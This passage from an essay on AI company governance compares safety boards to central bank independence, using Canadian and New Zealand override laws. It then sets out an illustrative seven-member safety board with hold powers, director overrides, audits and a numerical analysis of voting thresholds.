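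Trustees and members of a safety body have no stock to sell, and their work may matter more as AI models become more capable. But individual members probably become less independent over time, as managers get to know them and influence who succeeds them. Fixed terms that can't be renewed deal with this without ending the body's powers. If a charter also sets a date for reviewing those powers, the powers should continue unless a vote ends them. Otherwise, managers could abolish the body by blocking the vote.

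### Overruling in public

Central banks often keep interest rates higher than the government would like. In 1961 Canada's government thought monetary policy was too tight and introduced a bill to remove the central bank's governor, James Coyne, by declaring his job vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill and the Senate blocked it, but Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, accepted the job on condition that the government clarify who had the final say over monetary policy.

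The result was a 1967 amendment that lets the finance minister overrule the bank with a written directive. The law, quoted in R Street Institute's *Central Bank Independence*, requires the directive to be specific and to last for a stated period. The minister must first consult the governor and get the cabinet's approval. According to Kronick and colleagues, the government must also publish the directive and its reasons within 15 days if Parliament is sitting, and the governor would be expected to resign.

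The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* made stable prices the central bank's main goal. Section 12 let the government set a different economic goal by order for up to 12 months, and extend the order by up to 12 months at a time. The government had to publish the order and put it before Parliament. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* now sets the bank's objectives.

The 1989 act also protected the bank's policy on prices from being undermined through currency trading, which the finance minister could direct. If the governor thought a direction conflicted with stable prices, the governor could refuse it unless the government issued a formal order under section 12. At an AI company, extending every hold to transfers of the model would similarly prevent a transfer from being used to get around a hold.

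No Canadian government has ever issued a directive, according to the R Street article, and no New Zealand government appears to have used section 12. The need to act openly may have deterred ministers. But governors may also have given way in private, and the regular consultation that Canadian law requires between the minister and governor could settle most disputes early. Studies that Kronick and colleagues cite rank the Bank of Canada around the middle internationally for independence, and somewhat higher in practice than on paper. So the power to overrule the bank doesn't seem to have made it timid. Kronick and colleagues still worry that a government could abuse the power, and want Parliament to have more oversight of its use.

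An AI company could give its directors a similar power to overrule a safety hold. They would have to name the model, give their reasons and publish the safety body's objections. A central bank can reverse a bad interest rate decision at its next meeting, but a company may not be able to reverse a release, so it should publish the override before the release to give regulators time to respond. Publicity may deter directors less than ministers, because voters who dislike higher prices can remove a government, while shareholders may welcome the release.

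### A seven-member safety board

The design below combines these devices. It is an illustration that no company has tried, and its numbers are only starting points.

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | Seven outsiders who own none of the company's stock. Its independent directors, an outside trust and a group of universities choose two each, and its safety staff elect one |
| Terms | Seven years without renewal, with one seat changing each year |
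| Removal | Only for misconduct, incapacity or neglect. An outside arbitrator decides, and the member stays in office until then |
| Power | Can stop the training, testing, internal use, release or transfer of a model, but cannot approve any of these |
| Votes | Three to start a 30-day hold, four to renew it for 60 days at a time, and five once it has lasted 150 days. A new hold on the same model needs new evidence |
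| Information | Its own staff and outside testers. The clock stops while the company owes it information |
| Money | Three years' budget in a fund that the company must top up and cannot take back |
| Reasons | A public summary for every hold and every major release the board allows |
| Override | Two-thirds of the company's directors can overrule a hold on one named model after 14 days' public notice. They must vote again every 90 days, and cannot use the override to publish weights |
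| Audit | Two outside teams re-test a sample of released models each year. If they find two serious dangers that the board missed, the groups that chose its members can replace them at once |
| Enforcement | The board and the state attorney general can both go to court |

**Pressure from management.** A chief executive who wants to release a model in two weeks might hold back a worrying test result. The board's own testers may still find the problem, and delaying the documents only lengthens the board's hold on the release. Over several years, the chief executive might win over the two members chosen by the company's directors and the one elected by staff. The other four could still start a hold and renew it for up to 150 days.

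Management could also try to cut off the board's funding. The Bank of Canada normally funds itself with interest from its bonds, but since early 2023 it has paid out more interest than it earned. Kronick and colleagues fear that long-lasting losses could make the Bank dependent on the government, and want it to rebuild its reserves before it hands over profits again. An AI company could similarly be required to refill the safety board's fund before it paid executive bonuses.

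**Pressure from staff.** Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, this board can't fire the chief executive, and few staff are likely to resign over a 30-day hold. They might still threaten to resign over a long one, particularly if it delayed a chance to sell their shares. The company's directors could then publicly overrule the hold. The safety board would lose that decision, but its members would stay on to make the next one, whereas most of OpenAI's directors lost their seats as well as their decision.

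Investors can elect company directors who will overrule the safety board, even though they can't vote out the safety board itself. If the company has nine directors with staggered terms, investors who start without allies among them need two annual elections to win the six seats required to overrule a hold. Directors already in office may give in sooner if investors threaten to withhold money. The 14-day notice would give the attorney general time to ask a court to step in, but it wouldn't replace the withheld money, so a company short of cash could still overrule a justified hold.

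The three-vote rule will produce many needless holds. Suppose that 10 of 100 planned releases are dangerous. Each member sees danger in half of the dangerous releases and in 20% of the safe ones, and the members' mistakes are independent.

| Votes needed to start a hold | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped | Share of holds that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 7.7 of 10 | 13.3 of 90 | 37% |
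| Four | 5 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 62% |

Requiring only three votes lowers *q* from 0.62 to 0.37, but it catches more than half of the dangerous models that a four-vote rule would miss. If a needless 30-day hold causes a loss of 0.5 and a justified one avoids a loss of 10, the hold is worthwhile whenever *q* is above about 5%. This assumes that more testing during the 30 days shows which models are dangerous. However, the members' mistakes may not be independent. If all seven rely on the same misleading report, their votes provide little more evidence than one person's.

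Four mistaken members could block a safe model for 150 days, at a cost of about 2.5. For the hold to last longer, a fifth member would also have to be wrong, and the company's directors would have to leave it in place.

Suppose the board is too lax because five of its seven members never object to anything. Starting a hold takes three votes, so the two careful members can't start one, though they can publish their disagreement. If one of the five leaves next and a careful person takes the seat, the board will have the three votes within a year. If the two careful members' terms end first, it will take three years, even if every new member is careful.

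The audit offers a faster remedy, but only after the company has released dangerous models. The groups that chose the lax members would also choose their replacements. For a release that the company can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights, the outside teams would have to run their tests first.
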